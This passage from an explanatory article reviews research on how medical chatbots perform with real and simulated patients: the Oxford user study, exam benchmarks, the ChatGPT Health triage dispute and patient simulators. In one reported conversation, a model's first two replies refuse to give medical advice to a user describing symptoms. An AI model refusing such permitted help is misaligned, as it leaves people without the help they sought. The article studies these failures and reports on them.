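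Later tests suggest that newer models ask more questions but still tend to give advice first. By OpenAI's count, reported in The Star, ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as the version in the Oxford study did, but the article doesn't give the rate itself. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, July 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four invented cases that open with a vague message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it" from someone who may have a blood clot.

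In nine of the twelve model-case combinations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the twelve first replies asked at least three useful questions, often in the same message as the advice, but a patient in pain might not read as far as the questions. When the researchers instructed the models to ask questions first, none of the twelve gave early advice.

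Since a short instruction changed what the models did, it is hard to attribute the omissions to users alone. But the instruction did not reliably produce the right questions. In a case of vomiting that turned out to involve skipped insulin, only one of the three models given the instruction asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. Hua and colleagues ran each combination once and wrote the cases to be misleading, so the counts illustrate a pattern but don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

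*MedRoundsQA* (2026) suggests how much chatbots might gain from asking better questions. Its reviewers classified 943 test consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash had reached a wrong diagnosis. In 30%, the model never asked the few questions the reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it had enough evidence but hedged or fell back on general advice about tests.

Users' preferences can also leave a chatbot without information it needs. In one case in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests models on simulated users, a private and hurried patient wanted a focused answer from GPT-6 Sol. The model complied, and the conversation ended with important parts of the medical history missing.

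### How people describe symptoms outside the study

The Oxford participants were paid to play a patient, so their short messages might reflect a lack of interest. But other research suggests that people tend to leave things out when they write to a chatbot. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, believing that either a chatbot or a doctor would read them. The reports for the chatbot were less useful for judging urgency and averaged 228.7 characters, compared with 255.6 for the doctor. The difference appeared even among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

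The 10% shorter reports show that people hold back some things from a chatbot that they would tell a doctor. The researchers suspect this is because many people doubt whether a machine can understand what is particular about their case. The difference in length would not by itself explain why so many Oxford participants left out key symptoms.

In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), six of 15 participants worried that they would forget a key detail if they began with their most serious symptoms. Some tried to remember what doctors usually ask, such as when a symptom began and how severe it was, and used those questions as a checklist. Four of the five participants over 65 did this. The strategy is sensible, but people need to have seen enough doctors to know what they ask.

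*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest collection of real conversations, about 11,000 English-language health chats extracted from two public datasets. The average user message was 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and 55% of the conversations ended after one reply. In the Oxford sample, seven of the 16 users whose first message was incomplete added symptoms later, which a user who leaves after one reply cannot do.

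Many of these messages were short because they needed no more detail. Someone who asks what a vasectomy is, for example, has no symptoms to report. Others left out important information. One user asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and not something the user could act on. The collection shows how people ask questions, but nobody knows what was wrong with them, so it can't show how often they missed a correct diagnosis.

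### Mistakes with the details they had

More detail from the user did not always help. In two of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, it wrote almost entirely about a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other.

The scenarios deliberately include distracting details, and the models handled them well when given the full text. This suggests that a distracting detail misleads a model most when the model lacks the rest of the scenario. If so, "tell the chatbot more" is incomplete advice, since a user who adds the wrong detail may do worse than one who adds nothing. Four transcripts are very weak evidence for this, but a researcher could easily test it by giving the models scenarios one sentence at a time.

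Other errors had nothing to do with the symptoms. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number. The participants were in Britain, where the emergency number is 999.

Models also changed their assessments without explaining why. Amelung and colleagues quote a user who described abdominal pain so bad that it left them curled up. The model replied that the symptoms were "likely to be short-lived". When the user added that this had gone on for months, with vomiting twice in the past week, the model called the vomiting "a cause for concern". The user then asked twice how urgent it was, and both times the model replied that it could find no information.

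### From the model's suggestions to the user's answer

When a relevant condition came up in a conversation, other conditions usually did too. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of their suggestions were correct. Users then named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct.

Users were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34% were correct. If users had chosen among them at random, about 34% of the conditions in their answers would also have been correct, and the actual figure was 39%. The confidence intervals (32.3% to 35.9% for the models and 36.3% to 41.4% for users) do not overlap, so the improvement is probably real.

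Users therefore shortened the list without improving it much. Part of the 35-point drop comes from the scoring rule, which favors long lists because they are more likely to contain a correct condition. But a patient given several possible illnesses, with no idea which is likely, has not learned much.

Another conversation from Amelung and colleagues' study shows how hard it could be to pick out the right condition. The user was playing a 26-year-old new mother who was exhausted and short of breath. The first two replies were refusals to give medical advice, and the model then raised angina and a heart attack. When the user mentioned nearly fainting and looking pale, and asked for every possible cause, the model listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anemia and hypoglycemia (low blood sugar). Anemia was evidently the condition behind the scenario, but nothing in the reply marked it as more likely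 than the others.

Rebecca Payne, the GP on the research team, writes in her Gavi article that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis when they summarized their answer. Some had little besides the model's tone by which to judge its answers. Two users in the 30 transcripts seem to have trusted the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another user apparently held back some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions.

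Users may also have favored an explanation they already had in mind. Several asked mainly closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steer the model toward one possibility. Paruchuri and colleagues found that people also ask leading questions outside experiments. About 23% of messages asking about treatment contained one, such as whether a particular drug would work for a condition. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these messages and agreed that 18 asked about an inappropriate treatment.

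Agreement from an AI can make people more confident in a diagnosis they have already chosen. In a November 2026 experiment, reported in *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues had 81 people read short cases, choose one of three diagnoses and then hear a recorded AI recommendation. Participants changed their choice 45.7% of the time when the recommendation contradicted it and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by about one point on a seven-point scale, while disagreement lowered it by less than a tenth of a point.

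If the Oxford participants behaved similarly, many who began with a wrong idea would have kept it even after the model suggested a better one. But the comparison is loose. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues wrote the recommendations themselves and did not score any diagnosis as correct, so participants who kept their own choice were not necessarily wrong. Those participants were also mostly under 35, and each received a single clear verdict instead of a list of possibilities.

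Some users corrected the model. In a conversation about renal colic, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion. Bean and colleagues saw other users redirect the model after a mistake, and they conclude that people without medical training can handle a chatbot's errors in some cases. They do not report how many of the 30 users corrected the model.

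## What medical exam questions predict about real use

Bean and colleagues write that developers often test medical models on exam questions before releasing them. These tests don't require anyone to describe symptoms to the model or choose among its suggestions, the two steps at which the Oxford participants lost correct answers. The Oxford team therefore looked at how well exam scores would have predicted the results with users.

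MedQA, the most widely used set, takes its questions from medical licensing exams. In the US version, each question describes a patient, asks about diagnosis or treatment, and offers four answers. An invented but typical example might describe a 44-year-old woman with no fever and normal liver tests who has had three attacks of cramping pain in the upper right abdomen, each about an hour after a fatty meal. The model would choose between gallstones, a stomach ulcer, pancreatitis and appendicitis.

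One participant given the gallstones scenario sent Command R+ a short message that did not mention where the pain was. An exam question, by contrast, already includes the relevant findings from the patient's interview, examination and tests, and leaves out most irrelevant details. It also lists the right answer, so a model that would not have suggested gallstones on its own can still choose them as the best of four options.

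The exam tests knowledge that a chatbot needs. A model that can't identify gallstones from the tidy description is unlikely to identify them from the participant's message. It is harder to know how much else a good score predicts.

### The Oxford comparison

Bean and colleagues searched MedQA for questions that mentioned any condition on the doctors' lists and found 236. Coverage was very uneven, with 40 questions each for pneumonia and anemia, 30 each for pulmonary embolism and allergic rhinitis, 26 for gallstones, 24 for the common cold, 19 for ulcerative colitis, 11 for renal colic, 10 for subarachnoid hemorrhage and 6 for tinnitus. Each prompt began with five worked examples, a standard way to show a model the expected format. The models usually reached the pass mark for human candidates, which is about 60%.

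The researchers then compared each model's exam score on a topic with the results of the people who had used that model for the matching scenario, giving 30 pairs across ten scenarios and three models. The exam score was higher than users' score for naming conditions in all 30 pairs, and higher than their score for dispositions in 26. The four exceptions were one pair with Llama 3 and three with Command R+. In several pairs, the model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%.

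These percentages come from different tasks, so it is not surprising that they differ. Someone guessing at random would get 25% on a question with four answers, 20% on the five dispositions and close to 0% when naming conditions. But an exam score of 80% would still have been a very poor forecast of how often users would be right.

The models scored 94.9% on the full scenarios, a more realistic written test with no answer choices for the conditions, but this score predicted their users' results even less accurately than the exam scores did. Testing the models without users therefore seems to matter more than the exam format does.

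### Do exam scores carry any information about users?

Bean and colleagues describe exam performance as "largely uncorrelated" with the results from users. They don't report a correlation coefficient for this comparison, and with the data they had, they could easily have missed a real relationship.

Some of the exam scores are very imprecise. With six questions on tinnitus, one extra correct answer raises a model's score by 17 points. For a model whose true accuracy is 80%, the margin of error is roughly 32 points on six questions and still 12 points on 40.

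Chance variation in the question scores weakens any measured correlation. Suppose a model's true accuracy varies between topics with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 8 points. The average topic has about 24 questions, so at 80% accuracy, chance adds noise with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 24), also about 8 points. Half of the variance in the measured scores is then noise, which multiplies the correlation by √0.5, or 0.71, so a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.42. With ten topics, a correlation must reach 0.63 to be statistically significant. Using all 30 pairs adds less information than 30 independent pairs would, because they reuse the same ten scenarios and sets of questions.

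If a model's scores are all close to the maximum, the true differences between topics may be even smaller than in this example, and noise would make up more of the variation. The topics also differ in how much help people need. Most adults can recognize a cold without a chatbot, so a model's exam score on colds may have little to do with how well its users do on that scenario.

The Oxford study can't show whether a model with a higher exam score helps its users more. It tested only three models, and their users named a relevant condition at rates within about three percentage points of one another, which left almost no difference for an exam score to predict. All three models were also fairly capable, and one that failed the exam badly might have been much less useful to people.

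The study is strong evidence that exam scores overstate how often people will be right when they use a model, since the exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. It is only weak evidence that exam scores are unrelated to users' accuracy, because the results would probably look much the same if the two were moderately related.

### What the answer choices contribute

Exam scores also depend on the format of the exam, even with no user involved. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 2,576 questions from MedQA and two similar sets, first with answer choices and then without. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model's accuracy fell by at least about 24 points. The two models with specialized medical training, both versions of Google's MedGemma, had the largest drops.

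Lucky guesses explain only part of the drop. If the models answered 50.9% of the questions correctly without guessing and picked at random among four choices on the rest, they would score 50.9 + 49.1 / 4, or about 63%. The other 19 points of the drop must come from more than random guessing, such as ruling out implausible choices or picking out a listed answer that the model would not have produced on its own.

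However, the drop probably exaggerates how much knowledge the models lacked. Some exam questions make little sense without their choices. If a question asks which of several findings is most likely, a model that can't see the list can give a reasonable answer that doesn't match the key. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the free-text answers by comparing them with the key. An independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts, but the grader could have applied the key accurately and still marked reasonable answers wrong because the key was too narrow.

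Models may also have seen the questions during training, since MedQA is public. To test this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed the models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the question. The models reconstructed between 9.3% and 26.8% of the questions. In the multiple-choice format, models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the others. Easier questions may be easier to reconstruct, so memory may not explain all of this difference.

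Memorization can't explain most of the models' success, though. Each model correctly answered, but could not reconstruct, more than half of all the questions. The Oxford scenarios avoid the problem altogether because they were newly written.

### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

Two weeks after publishing the Oxford study, *Nature Medicine* published a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of clear emergencies. The researchers tested the product alone, pasting in written cases.

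The team, based at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version contained only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and lab results. The researchers entered each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the message played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier such as having no insurance. In each of its 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, which stood for monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency room immediately.

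The three doctors who judged the cases decided that half of them had a single correct answer. On these, ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the urgency scale, scoring 93.0% for patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 76.9% for those who should see one within 24 to 48 hours. It was too cautious in 64.8% of responses about patients who could stay at home.

The 51.6% figure for emergencies is 33 of 64 responses, all about two patients. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 responses about a patient with worsening asthma, and in 5 of 32 about a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and in one version had test results that suggested the lungs were beginning to fail. ChatGPT Health often noted that this patient could speak in full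 sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The researchers also tested four emergencies that were more obvious: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses. Including these, it made 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses emergencies, because a few hand-picked patients can't represent all the emergencies that people ask about. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases needing emergency care and handled textbook emergencies well, but did not mention that the under-triage finding came from two patients.

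For patients who could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health was right 65.6% of the time when it had measurements such as laboratory results, and 4.7% when it had only symptoms and history. People asking about a new symptom at home rarely have laboratory results, so an evaluation that supplies them could make a chatbot look much better at recognizing when people can stay at home than it would be in practice.

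Extra information could also do harm. In one scenario, the patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. All 16 responses included an alert directing the patient to a crisis line when the message gave only symptoms and history, but none of the 16 did when it also gave measurements. It's hard to see a good medical reason for that difference, and a test with only one version of the scenario would have missed it.

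### The same cases in four formats

The prompt in the Mount Sinai study was closer to an exam than to a normal conversation. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. According to Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested that objection on other models. They began with five models and 17 scenarios of their own, including an asthma case. GPT-5.2 sent the asthma patient to the emergency room in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude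 Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats.

In an early version of the paper, the researchers concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They withdrew that general claim after a second experiment, which used the Mount Sinai team's own 60 cases. In it, they tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 and the same four Claude and Gemini models, and varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer.

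| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right level of care | Emergencies scored as too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The emergency column covers the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases as the 51.6% figure, but without the variations in race, gender and circumstances. In these cases, free text made the models look worse instead of better.

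Much of that difference may come from the scoring. Two of the six models tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each scored every free-text reply by assigning it to one of the four levels. Replies to the ketoacidosis patient who reported only symptoms typically advised checking glucose and ketones (acids that build up in the blood) immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency room if the results were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no level for same-day care, so the scoring models often labeled this advice "within 24 to 48 hours", which counts as a missed emergency. Every free-text reply they scored as not urgent enough for these emergencies received that label.

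The doctor who checked a sample of the replies rated 20 of 23 as safe and did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency room. The correct answer is therefore in dispute for the asthma case, which accounted for most of the original study's errors.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues show convincingly that the 51.6% can't be used as a general rate of missed emergencies, but they haven't shown that ChatGPT Health is safe. The product wasn't available in Australia, where they work, and the Mount Sinai team's log lists its underlying model as the smaller GPT-5 mini. The models also produced a new answer in each format, so some may have given different advice, not just received different scores for the same advice. A patient also might not read "be seen today, and go to the emergency room if your ketones are high" as urgently as a doctor would.

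The Oxford participants similarly had to convert a chatbot's prose into one of five dispositions, and a reply with several conditions could reasonably lead one person to choose urgent primary care and another to choose A&E. The models alone scored 56.3% on dispositions in a multiple-choice format, and the researchers did not test whether free-text answers would have changed that score.

### When the case is still incomplete

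A study from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, shows how much a model's results can depend on the stage of a case. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao et al., 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases, starting with the patient's age, gender and symptoms and adding the physical examination and laboratory results later. At different stages, the models had to list possible diagnoses, choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment.

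Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information about a case. But every model failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The models received the next batch of information whether or not they had succeeded, so a poor early list did not prevent a correct final answer. A patient using a chatbot may not get past the first stage, especially if the first answer persuades them to stay at home.

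The 80% failure rate in the Boston study sounds worse than it is because, according to 2 Minute Medicine, any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure. A list with most of the right conditions could fail there but pass in the Oxford study, which required only one relevant condition. This difference in scoring probably explains much of the gap between 94.9% accuracy in the Oxford study and less than 20% in the Boston study, though the Boston models also had less information when they wrote their lists.

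Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the researchers turned off web search and the models' extended reasoning, so current products might do better. On the other hand, the models may have seen the published cases in training, which would have made the final diagnosis easier. The researchers' explanation is that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" where doctors keep several possibilities open. That would be a serious weakness in a chatbot talking to patients, who often begin with a vague complaint. But all-or-nothing scores can't show whether a model settled on one answer too early or gave a good list that missed one condition.

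*Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (2023), an earlier study by the same group, found the same pattern. Across 36 cases, ChatGPT did best on the final diagnosis, at 76.9%, and worst on the initial differential. The newer models are clearly better at the final diagnosis, but they still do worst at the beginning of a case.

### How medical testing has changed since 2023

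Licensing exams were a demanding test for language models a few years ago. In 2022, OpenAI's Codex scored 60.2% on MedQA, barely a pass, and GPT-4 reached 86.1% the following year. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 94.7% for both Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 87% for human experts. Qwen 3.5 9B, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, scored 91.9%.

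All 14 models in that comparison passed, so passing no longer distinguishes good medical models from mediocre ones. Other exam sets leave more room for improvement. On MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the best models scored 83.8%, compared with 90% for human experts.

Researchers have been moving toward tests other than exam questions, but few of these involve patients or clinicians in controlled conditions. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analyzed 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. The number of papers on medical question answering grew by about 17% per quarter, the slowest rate among the 14 areas, while the number on AI agents in medicine grew by about 50%. Only 2.5% of the publications reported a randomized, controlled or prospective study (one that follows participants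 forward in time), and 84 were randomized controlled trials.

The trials also tend to test old models. The median randomized trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. The Oxford study is typical, since OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, 21 months before the paper appeared. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to researchers' choice of models, because trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other studies of those families. But that group included only 22 trials, so the slowness of trials may still explain some of the delay.

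Models score much lower on newer tests that reveal information gradually than they do on exams. In *MedRoundsQA*, accuracy fell by 13 to 39 points when models had to get the facts through conversation with another model playing the patient.

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) needs no simulated patient because it fixes in advance what the patient reveals at each step. At every step, the model receives everything disclosed so far and writes a reply. A scoring model then classifies the reply as one of four actions: asking for more information, self-care or monitoring, non-urgent professional care, or urgent care.

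With only the patient's words as a prompt, the 11 models chose the right action between 33% and 52% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the range to between 46% and 64%. The models did worst when the right action was to ask for more information. They asked in only 19.0% of those cases without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often, they recommended a non-urgent visit to a professional instead.

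Performance improved once the patient had disclosed everything. Without the instruction, accuracy on the publicly released test cases averaged 46.5% across all steps but 59.2% on the last step. The last step contains a different mix of correct actions, so the extra information may not explain the whole improvement.

These scores also depend on how the scoring model classifies mixed replies. It has to give a single label to a reply that asks three good questions and also suggests seeing a doctor next week. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the same difficulty with triage letters. The cases may also contain debatable answers. GPT-5.5 drafted them from real medical dialogues, and a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee reviewed them, not experienced doctors.

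Because CARE-Bench fixes the patient's side of the conversation, a model gets credit for asking a good question but can't use it to learn about a symptom that comes later in the script. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing answers in advance to the questions a model is likely to ask, so that it can gather information before its advice is scored.

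## Can simulated patients stand in for real users?

To simulate a patient, developers give a language model a case description, tell it to play the patient, and let it talk to the chatbot they want to test. Unlike a script written in advance, the simulated patient can answer questions that the developers did not foresee, and nobody has to recruit volunteers.

Harvard Medical School reports that CRAFT-MD, a testing framework built on simulated patients, completed 10,000 conversations in 48 to 72 hours, plus 15 to 16 hours of expert evaluation. Without simulation, the same work would have taken people an estimated 500 hours of playing patients and 650 hours of expert review. Simulation also exposes nobody to bad advice, and developers can rerun the same patients after every change to a product. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), which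 evaluates a decision aid for antidepressants, describes user simulation as a controlled, scalable way to test without human trials. Simulation can replace those trials only if chatbots that do well with simulated patients also do well with real ones.

### The Oxford simulation

Bean and colleagues reran their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. Using a prompt adapted from CRAFT-MD, they told GPT-4o that it was a patient without medical knowledge who had to assess its own symptoms with an AI model's help. They instructed it to use lay language, keep its messages "reasonably short", and never invent symptoms or reveal that it was working from a written case.

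GPT-4o played the patient in every conversation, so that all three models faced the same simulated patient. It received a scenario and the two questions, sent the first message, and exchanged messages with the model under test until GPT-4o had answered both questions. The researchers ran each of the ten scenarios ten times with each model, for a total of 300 conversations. GPT-4o was also one of the three models tested, so a third of the conversations were between two copies of GPT-4o.

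The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with about 33.5% for the real participants, and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43.2%. A developer relying on the simulation would have expected almost twice as many users to name a relevant condition as actually did.

The simulation reproduced part of the problem. The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Accuracy fell by 34 points when simulated patients used them, a little more than half of the 61-point drop with real people. That would have given a careful developer good reason to worry. The disposition results would not have raised the same concern, because simulated patients scored one point higher than the models alone, while real users scored 13 points lower.

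The simulated patients may have done better than real users on conditions partly because they listed more of them, but the article doesn't report how many they named. List length can't explain why they also did better on dispositions.

### Ten runs with the same result

In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right disposition in all ten runs or in none, so the runs resembled one person answering ten times more than ten people answering once. Real people vary far more. Even if 80% of people would choose correctly, ten people picked at random would all be right only about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

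In the two chats about the student's headache, similar messages received opposite advice. A simulator that describes the headache almost the same way every time could easily lead to only one of these outcomes.

The lack of variation also makes the 57.3% less precise than it looks. The published margin of 5.6 points is calculated as if the 300 conversations were independent. If each of the 30 combinations in effect supplies only one result, the same formula gives a margin of about 18 points for the simulated patients' performance on new cases.

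Bean and colleagues also checked whether simulated and real users did well on the same scenarios. For each model, they plotted the simulated patients' accuracy on every scenario against the real users' accuracy and fitted a straight line. The slope is the number of points by which real users' accuracy rises, on average, for each extra point of simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that both rise by the same amount, while a slope of 0 would mean that the simulation doesn't help predict which scenarios people will find hard.

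| Model | Slope for dispositions | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

According to the fitted line for GPT-4o, people chose the right disposition 33 percentage points more often in a scenario that the simulated patients always got right than in one they always got wrong, but the interval is wide, from 8 to 58 points. The interval for Llama 3 just reaches zero, and the one for Command R+ extends well below zero.

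The slopes for dispositions are low partly because the simulator's scores are all-or-nothing. Suppose people are right 30% of the time in the hard scenarios and 60% in the easy ones. A simulator that scores 0% in every hard scenario and 100% in every easy one separates the two groups perfectly, but the slope is only 0.3. There is no sign of a relationship for conditions, but with ten scenarios per line, the study could have missed a moderate one.

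The experiment clearly shows that this simulator overstated how well people would do on these ten scenarios. It is much weaker evidence about simulation in general, because the researchers tried only one simulator model with one prompt. The prompt did not tell GPT-4o to forget a symptom, lose interest or suspect a hangover. Telling a model that it has no medical knowledge also doesn't remove that knowledge, and GPT-4o may have used it to pick out the important symptoms.

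### How simulated users differ from people

Much of the later research on realism comes from outside medicine. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks, involving flights and retail orders, to the same AI agent. An index from 0 to 100 combined four measures of how users behaved in conversation, one of how often the agent succeeded and one of how users rated it. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

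| Share of users' messages | People | GPT-4o playing the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a real customer might just ask for help with a return. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent, which completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The Oxford participant who reported stomach pains without giving their location was more like the real customers.

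The success rates come from an automatic check of the customer database, and people rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed it as successful. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, although the same check applied to both people and simulators. Zhou and colleagues also caution that their results may not extend to clinical conversations.

More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its behavior became more like theirs, but its realism index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in this small trial of 50 tasks.

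A simulator can also represent some groups of people less accurately than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work through 18 retail tasks with an AI agent. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American speakers of standard English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged across difficulty levels, success rates with simulated users differed from those with real users by 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The simulation was less accurate for the American group that the agent served worse, so testing a health chatbot only on simulated patients could similarly hide poor performance for some groups.

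In the same study, changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to nine points. In *MedRoundsQA*, by contrast, diagnostic accuracy stayed within two points when the researchers swapped the patient model on 100 cases. Its simulated patients had to answer strictly from a medical record, which left them little room to differ. Agreement between patient models shows that a test is repeatable, but the simulated patients could all differ from real ones in the same way.

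*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 real chatbot conversations, 215 of them about general health, mental health or nutrition, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six simulators that worked from a prompt averaged between 309 and 2,102 words, revealed more about themselves and gave the chatbot much more praise.

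General health was one of the topics where simulated users' apparent knowledge least resembled real users'. The real messages suggested richer and more specific knowledge, perhaps because people asking about their own illness may have lived with it for a while, an experience that a one-line task description mostly leaves out.

Liu and colleagues compared whole sets of conversations because a simulated conversation can look natural on its own. *VeriSim* (2026), for example, adds communication problems to simulated patients' messages, and human evaluators rated the results 4.05 out of 5 for realism. The added problems cut the medical models' accuracy by roughly 15 to 25 points. The size of that drop depends on how often the problems occur, and a high realism rating doesn't establish that real patients have them as often as the simulated ones do.

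Simulation has worked better for other tasks. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared simulated users with 909 real conversations about math tutoring and document writing, and recommends simulated users as an efficient way to evaluate assistants. Those tasks may be easier to simulate than a medical consultation, since someone who wants a letter written usually knows what to tell the assistant.

### Simulators trained on real messages

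Most simulators are models trained to be helpful assistants and then told to act like users. UserLM was instead trained on messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, it came closest to real users on most measures. Its mix of praise, complaints and other feedback differed from that of real users by 6.7 points, while the other simulators differed by at least 25. But UserLM had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from WildChat, the public collection it was trained on.

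UserLM did much worse in the customer-service study, scoring 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below GPT-4o's 71.2. UserLM sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The agent it was talking to also succeeded less often than with people, which the researchers attribute to UserLM's difficulty in following complex instructions, not to greater realism. UserLM seems to be good at writing like a member of the public, but not at sticking to the facts of the case, which a simulated patient also has to do.

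*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) splits the work of simulating a patient between two models. UserLM writes a patient's phrasing for each symptom in advance, and a second model chooses which phrase answers the examiner's question. This should keep the facts accurate, but it means the second model decides what the patient mentions. Many of the Oxford participants went wrong in deciding what to mention, so natural phrasing alone would not reproduce their mistakes.

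The evidence that real messages help is better when developers use simulators to train chatbots. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulators and asked 283 people to compare the results. The copy whose simulator had been trained on real messages beat the original assistant 58.1% of the time. The copy whose simulator was an ordinary role-playing model won 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. On a separate benchmark, enlarging the simulator trained on real messages improved the results, but using a larger role-playing model did not.

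These were general conversations, and a simulator that makes a good training partner may still give a poor estimate of how often users will go wrong. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) comes closer to testing that by checking whether simulators criticize an assistant at the same points as real users did in 4,000 conversations. The Oxford scenarios and transcripts are public, so researchers could run an even more direct test by giving newer simulators the same ten cases and seeing whether they leave out the same symptoms and settle on the same wrong answers as the study's participants did.

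### Finding faults before patients do

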